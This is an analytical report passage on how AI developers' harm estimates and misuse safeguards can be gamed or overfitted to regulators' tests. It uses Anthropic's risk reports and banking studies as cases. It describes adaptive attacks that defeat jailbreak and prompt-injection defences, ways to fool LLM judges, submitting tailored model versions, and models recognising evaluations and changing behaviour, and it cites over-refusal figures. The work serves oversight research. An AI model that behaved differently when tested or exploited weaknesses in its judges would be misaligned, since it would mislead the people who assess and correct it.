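| Success without AI | Attack plans scored 25% | Controlled trial |
| Success with an unsafeguarded model | Attack plans scored 63% | Controlled trial of an older model |
| Evasion time | At least 33 hours, 50 on average | Red-teaming of an earlier classifier |
| Availability of public universal jailbreaks | At most one day in five to ten | Judgement |

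The two scores for attack plans come from a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude scored 63 per cent, 2.53 times as high as the other group. Anthropic's threshold for requiring ASL-3 protections was 2.8 times, or 70 per cent, which was within the score's 13-point margin of error. Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway, so in this case it clearly responded to the uncertainty with caution.

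However, a score for a written plan doesn't measure the chance of success, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic also didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections. That makes sense if the trials are only used to decide which protections to apply, but a harm model then lacks an up-to-date value for one of its most important inputs.

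The evasion times come from a public challenge. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on one question about chemical weapons, only four did so on all eight. The fifty-hour figure is the average for those four, and nobody knows how long the other 335 would have needed, which makes the figure pessimistic. Anthropic points out other differences that make it optimistic. The production classifiers are smaller than the ones in the challenge and cannot block as many legitimate requests, so they may be easier to get past.

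The forecast about public jailbreaks is the most interesting number because later events could contradict it. Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks that anybody could find with a search engine to be available on at most one day in five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It gave reasons for expecting them to be rare, but no calculation for those figures. If the days were scattered, they would be of little use to an attacker who needs weeks of help, but 36 days in a row might be enough.

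In February 2026 Anthropic revisited the forecast and said it knew of no such jailbreak in the previous six months or more, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that its own testers and bounty hunters found privately. It had also put less weight on offline monitoring, in which classifiers examine conversations afterwards, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The 2025 report had described this monitoring as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks, so although Anthropic deserves credit for checking its forecast, it had cut back one means of doing so.

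Outsiders cannot see everything behind these ratings. In 2025 Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal. In February it listed eight ways an attacker might get sustained help but redacted one completely, along with a subsection on safeguards and some of the evidence on how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. It cited public safety, which is plausible because a precise description of a weak point would help attackers. But readers cannot tell whether the redacted route contributes a hundredth of the total risk or half of it.

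### A range of 400 and a new threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second Risk Report, which includes a rough calculation of the risk from new weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Its overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

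Multiplying the estimates for the three steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group, which matches the overall figures if there are ten such groups. With 20 groups, the upper estimate would be 1 in 25. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, although no step varies by more than a factor of ten.

Mowshowitz thinks the estimates for several of the steps are too low. He argues that states have often attempted such programmes, and that the history of accidents makes 5 to 20 per cent look very low for eventual use. He adds that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives. This last objection matters most for a harm target, because the developer is responsible for the uplift, and a single range for success doesn't separate uplift from the rest of the risk.

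Anthropic had also changed the threshold for this kind of weapon. In the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) dates the revision to May 2026 and says it was meant to track the threat better. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The August report then found that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. That finding would at least have raised the question of whether a model had crossed the old threshold.

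Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the change. Almost any capable model helps a biologist somewhat, so a threshold that counts all significant help may be too broad to be useful. Anthropic also published the change with the alterations marked, and no source shows that it chose the wording to clear a particular model. Still, CSET argued that developers should have to set their criteria beforehand so that they cannot adjust them ahead of a release, and this criterion changed within three months of the first Risk Report. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

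OpenAI's published reasoning has a similar structure. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise this risk, but doesn't give an acceptable probability. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the High safeguards although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A year later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

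The 2021 baseline matters because an older baseline makes uplift larger. Anthropic's 2025 report measured harm against the tools of 2023, which already included some capable chatbots. A developer could lower its uplift much further by measuring it against whatever its competitors sell today. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, one more such model adds almost no risk, and every developer could make the same argument about the others. Anthropic's February report avoids this by assessing both the risk added beyond other developers' systems and the risk if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. It gives both the same rating.

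### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also disclosed that the February rating had relied on a false assumption. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with ASL-3 classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers that block biological weapons requests did not run on the contractors' traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

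The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewing flagged traffic therefore could not have revealed the problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog rud.is, argues that such a long failure in a control is serious whatever its consequences, when the failure also disabled the control's logging.

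The February report had listed the people who could use the models without these classifiers: up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company, holders of security clearances using a government version, and a few hundred others. The list omitted the contractors, who were several times as numerous as the company users. Anthropic regularly tested whether its classifiers blocked the same prompts on its own platform and on those of Amazon and Google, but it left the contractor platforms out of these tests. It later acknowledged that it had not considered them as a source of risk.

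Both earlier reports contain a footnote about periods when classifiers fail and harmful requests get answers. Anthropic wrote that it expected such periods to be rare and would treat them as somewhat like periods when a universal jailbreak is available, although worse. By that measure, the contractors had the equivalent of a jailbreak every day for eleven months, instead of one day in five to ten.

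To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

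This is only partly reassuring, because staff would not have seen a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and the argument about length again assumes that short exchanges give attackers little help. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist without its knowledge, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can't tell how large a change that is, since Mowshowitz finds no strict definition of either term.

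In the terms used earlier, this was an honest error, not evidence of gaming. No source suggests that anyone who worked on the February report knew about the setting, and Anthropic found the error, published it and corrected its rating in the unfavourable direction. The mistake was to assume that everyone who used the model had to get past the safeguards. Sensitivity tests on a harm model would miss this mistake, because the assumption is not one of the inputs to Clymer and colleagues' calculation.

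Outsiders sometimes find weaknesses too. The evaluation organisation METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a different part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a few reports from one company are not enough to show whether developers' estimates tend to favour the developer. Testing that requires many estimates, outcomes to compare them with, and firms that gain by different amounts from a low estimate, all of which exist in banking.

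### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital because they regard it as more expensive than borrowing. Under the standardised approach in Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, a regulator sets the requirement using fixed weights, and a €100 million loan to a company without a credit rating generally needs €8 million of capital. Basel II also let banks, with their supervisor's approval, use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. A formula then turns each estimate into a capital requirement.

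Suppose the loan runs for two and a half years and the bank would lose 45 per cent of it in a default. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1 per cent, the formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If it puts the probability at 0.5 per cent for the same borrower, the requirement falls by almost a quarter, to about €5.6 million. A harm target creates the same temptation to underestimate risk, since the firm that has to meet the requirement also supplies the estimate.

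Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what German banks did with this freedom. Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007, and the banks that adopted it moved their loans over in stages. For several years, therefore, a bank's own estimates of default risk affected how much capital it needed for some loans but not for others, although it estimated the risk of both. Behn and colleagues could compare both sets of estimates with the defaults that followed.

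In a version of the paper that the European Central Bank published in 2016, the estimates used for regulation were too low by between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. In the example above, an error of half a point would reduce the capital from €7.4 million to €5.6 million. The underestimation was concentrated where the estimates determined a bank's capital, and it was greater at banks that had more to gain. The financial crisis, which began soon after the reform, is unlikely to explain this pattern, because a recession or a poor model should affect a bank's estimates whether or not they determine its capital.

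The interest rates suggest that the banks knew loans made under the model-based approach were riskier than they reported. The banks charged more for these loans, while reporting risks that led to lower capital requirements. Statistics alone can hardly come closer to showing that the banks privately held higher estimates.

Banks in the German design did not choose at random which loans to move first, which is a weakness. If they began with the types of loan they understood least, honest errors would be larger for those loans. But that would not easily explain why the errors were mostly in the banks' favour, or why the interest rates were higher.

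*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017), examines banks' trading losses. Banks report a "value at risk", which here is the trading loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the estimate is accurate, losses should exceed it two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Under the Basel rules of the period, the capital requirement was the value at risk multiplied by at least three. If a bank's losses exceeded its figure on more than four days in the year, the multiplier rose in steps, up to four. Reporting too low a value therefore lowers a bank's capital requirement immediately but risks a higher multiplier later.

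Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often in the next quarter. A bank short of capital has more reason to report a low figure, so this is consistent with strategic reporting. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

Honest error could produce a similar pattern, because a turbulent market causes losses that reduce a bank's capital and also makes a model built on calmer data underestimate risk. Begley and colleagues therefore also looked at a threshold in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. They found that underreporting changed with the benefit, whereas there would be no reason to expect an outdated model to become less accurate at that threshold.

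The third study needed no data on defaults or losses. When several banks share one large loan, each estimates the probability that the borrower will default. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018) compared these estimates for shared loans in the United States. They found that the bank with less capital was often the more optimistic one, giving a lower probability of default. Competent banks may disagree about a borrower, but there is no innocent reason for their disagreements to follow this pattern. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be explained by some banks being consistently worse at estimating or more optimistic than others.

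Across a whole portfolio, banks' estimates of the probability of default could differ by up to one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third. Estimates made by banks with little capital were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans. As in Germany, the interest rates seem to have reflected something that the reported risks left out.

### Motive and the limits of statistics

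All three studies separate strategy from error by testing whether a firm's estimates are lower when it gains more from a low estimate. In the German study, the gain varied between loans. In the trading study, it varied over time and at a step in the rules. In the study of banks that shared loans, it varied with the banks' capital.

Such a test can rule out honest error unrelated to the gain, but it has much more trouble distinguishing deliberate gaming from motivated optimism. Analysts who sincerely lean towards low estimates produce figures that follow the incentive just as closely as deliberate underreporting does. No individual loan in these data proves that anybody lied. The interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew their estimates were too low, but in a large bank the people who set prices may not be the people who report to the supervisor.

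Supervisors had approved banks' own risk models in advance, but the estimates were still too low. The Basel Committee later limited how far these models could reduce banks' capital requirements. It could do this without establishing whether the underestimates were deliberate.

### How far the comparison with banking holds

The main difference between the two fields is how often the outcome occurs. A bank with 10,000 similar loans that predicts a default rate of 1 per cent expects 100 defaults a year. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, it will see about 150. If defaults were independent, chance would usually move the total by only ten or so. But recessions make defaults cluster, so it takes a supervisor several years of data to find out that the estimate was too low.

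The methods of Behn and Begley and their colleagues, which compare estimates with outcomes, would fail for catastrophic misuse because such events are too infrequent. The numerical harm target discussed earlier has the same problem. Even at the top of Anthropic's range for new biological weapons, 1 in 50 per decade, there is a 98 per cent chance of a decade without such an attack.

They could work for parts of a harm model, because some inputs concern frequent events or facts that somebody can check at any time. Examples are Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks and the assumption that the classifiers were running. Common forms of cybercrime also produce more data than biological attacks do, though victims of cybercrime often conceal it.

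Banks and AI developers also have different incentives to underestimate risk. Every small reduction in a bank's estimate lowers the capital it must hold, but a developer that rates its own risk in words gains nothing from a reduction that leaves the rating at "low". A numerical harm target would give developers a stronger incentive, but mainly near the limit, where a small reduction decides whether a product can be sold. A regulator might then expect suspiciously many estimates just below the limit.

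The comparison of shared loans applies best to AI because it doesn't require a catastrophe to check estimates against. The number of people who attempt biological attacks each year, and their chance of success without AI, do not depend on whose chatbot is under review. If one developer's figures for these were consistently lower than everyone else's, and fell further before each launch, that would match the pattern Plosser and Santos found. Supervisors can create such comparisons by giving every firm the same test portfolio to assess. But Plosser and Santos had many banks and a large number of shared loans, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A regulator also could not compare these companies' assumptions about attackers unless the companies wrote them down as numbers. Anthropic's February report does not give a number for the attempts it expects each year.

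## How safeguards become overfitted to a regulator's test attacks

A developer can lower a harm estimate by changing one number in a calculation. Improving a robustness score takes more effort because the score comes from attacks on a working system. But every stage of a robustness test offers a way to improve the score without making misuse harder, and several of these ways involve no dishonesty.

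Suppose a regulator allows at most 1 per cent of attack attempts to succeed. Its testers write a list of harmful requests, combine them with jailbreaks and send the resulting prompts to the system under test, which includes the model, its classifiers and their settings. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer gives harmful help. The score is the attack success rate. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has the same stages, except that the red-teamers invent their own attacks and the result is an evasion time.

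### Protecting only the tested subjects

No test can cover every harmful request, so testers use a sample. If a developer knows that the sample is mostly about viruses and nerve agents, it can collect plenty of training data on those and very little on toxins. Its score will accurately reflect how well the safeguards work on the tested subjects, but they will do little to stop an attacker who asks about toxins.

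Clymer and colleagues want the requests to cover each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions in which an attacker would make them. They also want the developer to hide the requests and the method of writing them from the team that builds the safeguards. Engineers who knew the method could write thousands of similar requests and train on those without seeing the real list.

Some requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, so a developer may test a less dangerous subject instead. Clymer and colleagues accept this if the developer can justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trains its safeguards just as thoroughly on the real subject. Anthropic's public challenge asked about chemical weapons, although its risk reports mostly concern biological ones. The results apply to biological weapons only if the classifiers work about equally well on both subjects. Nothing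 suggests that they don't, but a developer that wanted a flattering result could put most of its effort into safeguards for the substitute.

### Training on known attacks

If the developer knows which attacks the testers will use, it can train on them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how little this may achieve. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. More than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

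| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

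The developers of the defences in the second row hoped that training on a variety of attacks would also protect against new ones. MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent of the attacks in a fixed public test set but 96 per cent of the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed in image recognition research. Only training that kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model produced meaningful robustness there, and only against the kinds of attack it generated.

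More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition, and collectively they succeeded in every case. On a selected subset, an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the human participants as a group. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed. But real safeguards also face many attackers, who can share what works. A regulator that replaced its fixed list with one good automated attacker would probably still overrate some safeguards.

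Fixed sets of attacks mislead badly, according to Nasr and colleagues, because they are small, which makes overfitting easy, and because real attacks will inevitably differ from the ones in the set. In most uses of machine learning, a model that has partly memorised its examples is still useful on similar cases, but an attacker looks for the cases that the examples missed.

None of this shows that anyone gamed a test. Nasr and colleagues blame weak evaluation habits, such as reusing old attack prompts or running generic attacks with little computing power. The researchers who published the defences had no regulatory limit to meet, though they had reason to want good results.

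The study also provides only part of the evidence needed for a harm model. Most of the 12 defences target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. Nasr and colleagues describe only RPO and Circuit Breakers as aimed mainly at jailbreaks. They also deliberately used ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. And they tested each defence in isolation, without account bans, which would slow down an attacker who needs many tries. A defence that always fails in the end might still delay a novice for weeks, and a harm model has to include an estimate of that delay.

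Evidence about safety filters supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts created for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. For IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 percentage points.

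Young suspects that the public prompts were in training data. That may be right, but the new prompts also differed in kind, with many presenting a harmful request as business or research. Such requests might be harder for any filter to detect. Greater difficulty would not easily explain why one filter lost 57 points and another fewer than seven, unless the second had also scored poorly on the public prompts. A small gap does not guarantee safety either. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was one of two filters that sometimes generated harmful content when they should have blocked it.

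### Refusing the form of an attack

Training can teach a classifier to react to how an attack looks rather than what it requests. Suppose the testers write many of their attacks in a simple code. A classifier that blocks every coded message will get a perfect score on those attacks, but it will also block harmless coded requests, such as one for a soup recipe, and an attacker can get around it by not using the code.

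A test made up only of harmful requests cannot show whether a model refuses encoded requests regardless of their content. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, therefore also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, both encoded and in plain text. A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmless encoded requests but only 10 per cent of harmless plain ones has failed badly, because it is reacting mostly to the encoding. If it refuses 95 per cent of the plain ones as well, the encoding has little effect on its refusals.

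Ordinary wording can have the same effect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused clearly harmless requests because they contained particular words. Llama 2 would not explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The study also found that a model could look well calibrated on one benchmark and refuse far too much on another.

Models that refuse more harmful prompts generally refuse more harmless ones too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and excessive refusals across the models it tested. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent for safety but answered only 78 to 84 per cent of harmless borderline questions.

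Such broad caution isn't gaming, because a model that refuses everything to do with viruses does make misuse harder, even though it also refuses biology students. The protection is illusory only if the refusals depend on features that an attacker can leave out. If a rule sets only a minimum refusal rate, both kinds of model pass, and the one with illusory protection is better for business because it turns away fewer customers.

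### Submitting a special version

A developer can also leave its product unchanged and submit something else for testing. The clearest documented cases come from public chatbot rankings, although these measure popularity rather than safety. On Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared in second place on LMArena's ranking. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta had used an "experimental chat version" for the ranking, and that the standard version came 32nd once LMArena had tested it. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, and it ranked fifth instead of second when LMArena corrected for style. The drop to 32nd exaggerates the difference in scores, because neighbouring models often score almost the same. But most people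 who saw "Llama 4 Maverick" in second place would have assumed that they could download that model.

Meta's announcement had disclosed the difference to some extent by mentioning the experimental version next to the score, but the software developer and blogger Simon Willison admitted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he had missed this at first. LMArena complained in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to please voters. LMArena then changed its rules.

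Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to services that had not yet set up the model properly.

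Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, adds that LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving the company after disagreements about its direction. His remark is therefore good evidence that the team chose its models strategically, though not quite a confession by the people responsible. The tailored entry is consistent with it.

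For misuse safeguards, the equivalent would be to submit a system with strict classifier settings and then release it with looser ones. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by requiring that any difference between the tested and deployed safeguards make the test harder to pass. The two can also differ by accident, as happened when Anthropic's classifiers were not running on its contractors' traffic.

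### Choosing the luckiest version

Developers can get an inflated score without tailoring a version to the test, by testing many versions and keeping the one that does best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and that developers could withdraw versions without publishing their scores. Every score is partly luck, so the highest of many usually overstates how good that version is.

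To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

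LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that anyone may test as many versions as LMArena has capacity for, under a policy LMArena published in March 2024. It objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much versions vary. By its own calculation, a developer that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also attributes the difference between the identical copies to statistical noise, because their margins of error overlap.

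That last point is correct, but noise is exactly what a developer exploits when it picks the highest of several scores. LMArena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison was disappointed by this reply because a developer can look at all the scores before deciding which model to release. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. They disclose this.)

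Even if LMArena is right that the gain is small, a small gain can decide a pass-or-fail test. Suppose attacks on a system actually succeed 2 per cent of the time, twice the regulator's limit, and the system passes if no more than five of 500 independent attempts succeed. A single version would pass about 6.5 per cent of the time. A developer that can test ten equally weak versions, each with a fresh set of attempts, has a 49 per cent chance that at least one will pass. New votes would correct this kind of luck on Chatbot Arena, but nothing corrects it if the regulator's testing ends when the product goes on sale.

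### Models that recognise the test

Even if the developer submits the right version, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It revealed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Evaluators who rely on a model's remarks to detect this awareness would miss most of these cases.

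A model's recognition of a test matters for safeguards only if it affects the model's refusals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They identified the units in the network whose activity differed most when a model wrote that it was being tested, then fixed 5,000 of them at their usual level for the rest of its reasoning. This reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 13 and 52 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4 per cent.

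One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests after the change. Feng and colleagues found that the written remarks accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the drop. About half of it occurred because the same units also promote refusal directly. This makes a fall in refusals after researchers suppress test awareness weaker evidence that a model had been refusing because it thought somebody was watching.

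*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models, 24 of which could distinguish tests from real use better than chance. This study too found that the ability to detect a test, the tendency to act on it and the ease of controlling that behaviour were only weakly related, with one significant correlation out of 15. Nayan and colleagues nevertheless warn that refusal rates in a test may be an optimistic upper limit on how safely a model behaves in use.

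Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models carried out more harmful tasks when researchers made them more aware of being tested, perhaps because they treated the consequences as unreal. Reducing this awareness had different effects on different models. A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from a score.

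Developers may produce this behaviour unintentionally. Feng and colleagues found that in the open model OLMo 3, remarks about being tested were about equally common after each of the first two stages of later training, but much more common after the third, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

O'Brien thinks a model's ability to recognize tests matters much less when testing its vulnerability to attack than when testing its abilities or tendencies. This seems right up to a point, since a model that refuses a prompt because it looks like a test will also refuse an attacker's prompt that looks the same. The score overstates the model's resistance to attack only if red-teamers and real attackers write noticeably different prompts, for instance because the red-teamers all work from one list of requests.

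### Satisfying the judge

A large test can produce thousands of answers, far more than experts could read, so testers often use a language model to judge them. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, a developer can train its system to benefit from them. The developer might do this without noticing, because if it uses the same judge during training, it will tend to keep whatever changes raise the judge's scores.

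The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* classified 61 to 70 per cent of answers to harmless plain-text prompts as successful jailbreaks. On harmful prompts, the success rate it reported almost exactly matched the share of answers that were not refusals, so it was detecting refusals rather than harm. A second judge counted answers as refusals when they merely repeated the prompt.

The scoring rule also matters. Feng and colleagues explain that SorryBench counts an answer that gives part of the harmful help as compliance, even if it comes with disclaimers. AgentHarm, which tests models on longer tasks, counts an attempt as refused if any of the model's messages is a refusal. A model could therefore refuse once, go on to help, and still improve its refusal rate on AgentHarm.

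*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open judges on answers in different styles and on altered answers, for example with harmless text added before and after the original. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can deceive judges like any other machine-learning model, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A judge can raise a false alarm or miss a successful attack, but developers have much more reason to investigate the false alarm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that a broken safety test reports by default that no attack succeeded, which doesn't prompt anyone to look for a fault.

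Clymer and colleagues use a measure that is harder to satisfy by changing only the assistant's tone. The red-teamer submits whatever useful information he has extracted, and a grader scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Adding disclaimers therefore doesn't change the score. The measure still depends on accurate grading.

An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how much a developer can gain by knowing a test's questions and which answers its judge rates highly. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different proportions of data from Chatbot Arena. As the proportion rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard doesn't represent its ranking, because ArenaHard has only 500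 fixed items and uses a language model as the judge. This weakens the paper's case against LMArena, but the result is still relevant to regulators, who might use a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge.

### The patching dilemma

When a red team finds an attack that works, a responsible developer fixes the weakness, often by adding the attack to the training data for its model and classifiers. Leaving the weakness open to keep the test valid would expose the public to a known danger. But once the developer has trained on an attack, the safeguards' success against it is no longer evidence that they would stop attacks the developer hasn't seen.

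Suppose 200 different methods would get past a system's safeguards, and the red team knows 50 of them. The developer patches all 50, so none work when the red team repeats its attacks. The safeguards get the same perfect score whether the patches also block most of the other 150 methods or block only the 50 they were written for. In the first case, the safeguards have improved a lot. In the second, an attacker who picks one of the 200 methods at random still gets through three times out of four.

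Clymer and colleagues bar the developer from training on the red team's queries, except by patching, so that safeguards don't overfit to the red team's strategies. They allow patching because it is one of the safeguards that real attackers will face. In their example, the developer updates its models every 24 hours with jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, people report online, or bounty hunters submit.

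The test then has to reproduce the pace of patching. A novice planning an attack can use only a few answers a day because he needs the rest of his time for other work, but a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next daily update. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch after every three successful requests in the test, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. Their hypothetical experts judge that novices wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day.

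Clymer and colleagues call more frequent patching in the test conservative, but it makes the safeguards stronger in the test than in use. Whether this patching is fair depends on how quickly the developer finds out about real jailbreaks. The developer learns of every red-team success because the red-teamers submit their results. A real attacker has no reason to submit anything, and if his jailbreak also gets past the output classifier, he may be able to use it for months. The red-teamer has to find a new method after three answers, and the developer includes the time this takes in the evasion time it reports.

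The rule also doesn't specify how broad a patch should be or prevent patches from building up over many rounds. If the same red team keeps attacking, it may run out of ideas, and its evasion time will then rise even though a newcomer with different ideas could evade the safeguards as quickly as before. Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by including participants in a public bounty programme and letting red-teamers look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets. A developer that relied on a small permanent team could fully comply with the rule and still end up with overfitted safeguards.

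The invented example from the discussion of harm models shows how large the resulting error could be. In that example, the developer needed safeguards that delayed attackers by 12.7 weeks to reduce uplift from 100 deaths a year to the limit of 10. Suppose that, after many rounds of patching, the red team needs 12.7 weeks to get past the safeguards, but attackers using methods it never tried need only one. The developer would report an uplift of 10 deaths a year when the true figure is about 88, because its calculation assumes that 28 per cent of attackers will outlast the safeguards, when about 90 per cent will. The safeguards would prevent about 12 deaths a year, rather than the 90 the developer calculated.

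## How a regulator can detect an optimistic harm model

Suppose a developer claims that its AI system will cause an average of one catastrophic event a century, when the true rate is one a decade. If such events are independent and the rate is steady, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so a regulator can calculate how reliably a count of events would distinguish the two rates. Over 100 years, it would expect one event if the claim is true and ten if it is false. If it rejected the claim after five or more events, it would wrongly reject a true claim about 0.4 per cent of the time and catch the false one about 97 per cent of the time.

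No regulator can wait that long, and shorter periods are much less effective. Each rule in this table has about a 0.5% chance or less of rejecting a true claim.

| Years of observation | Reject the claim at | Chance of rejecting a true claim | Chance of catching the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 events | 0.5% | 26% |
| 30 | 3 events | 0.4% | 58% |
| 100 | 5 events | 0.4% | 97% |

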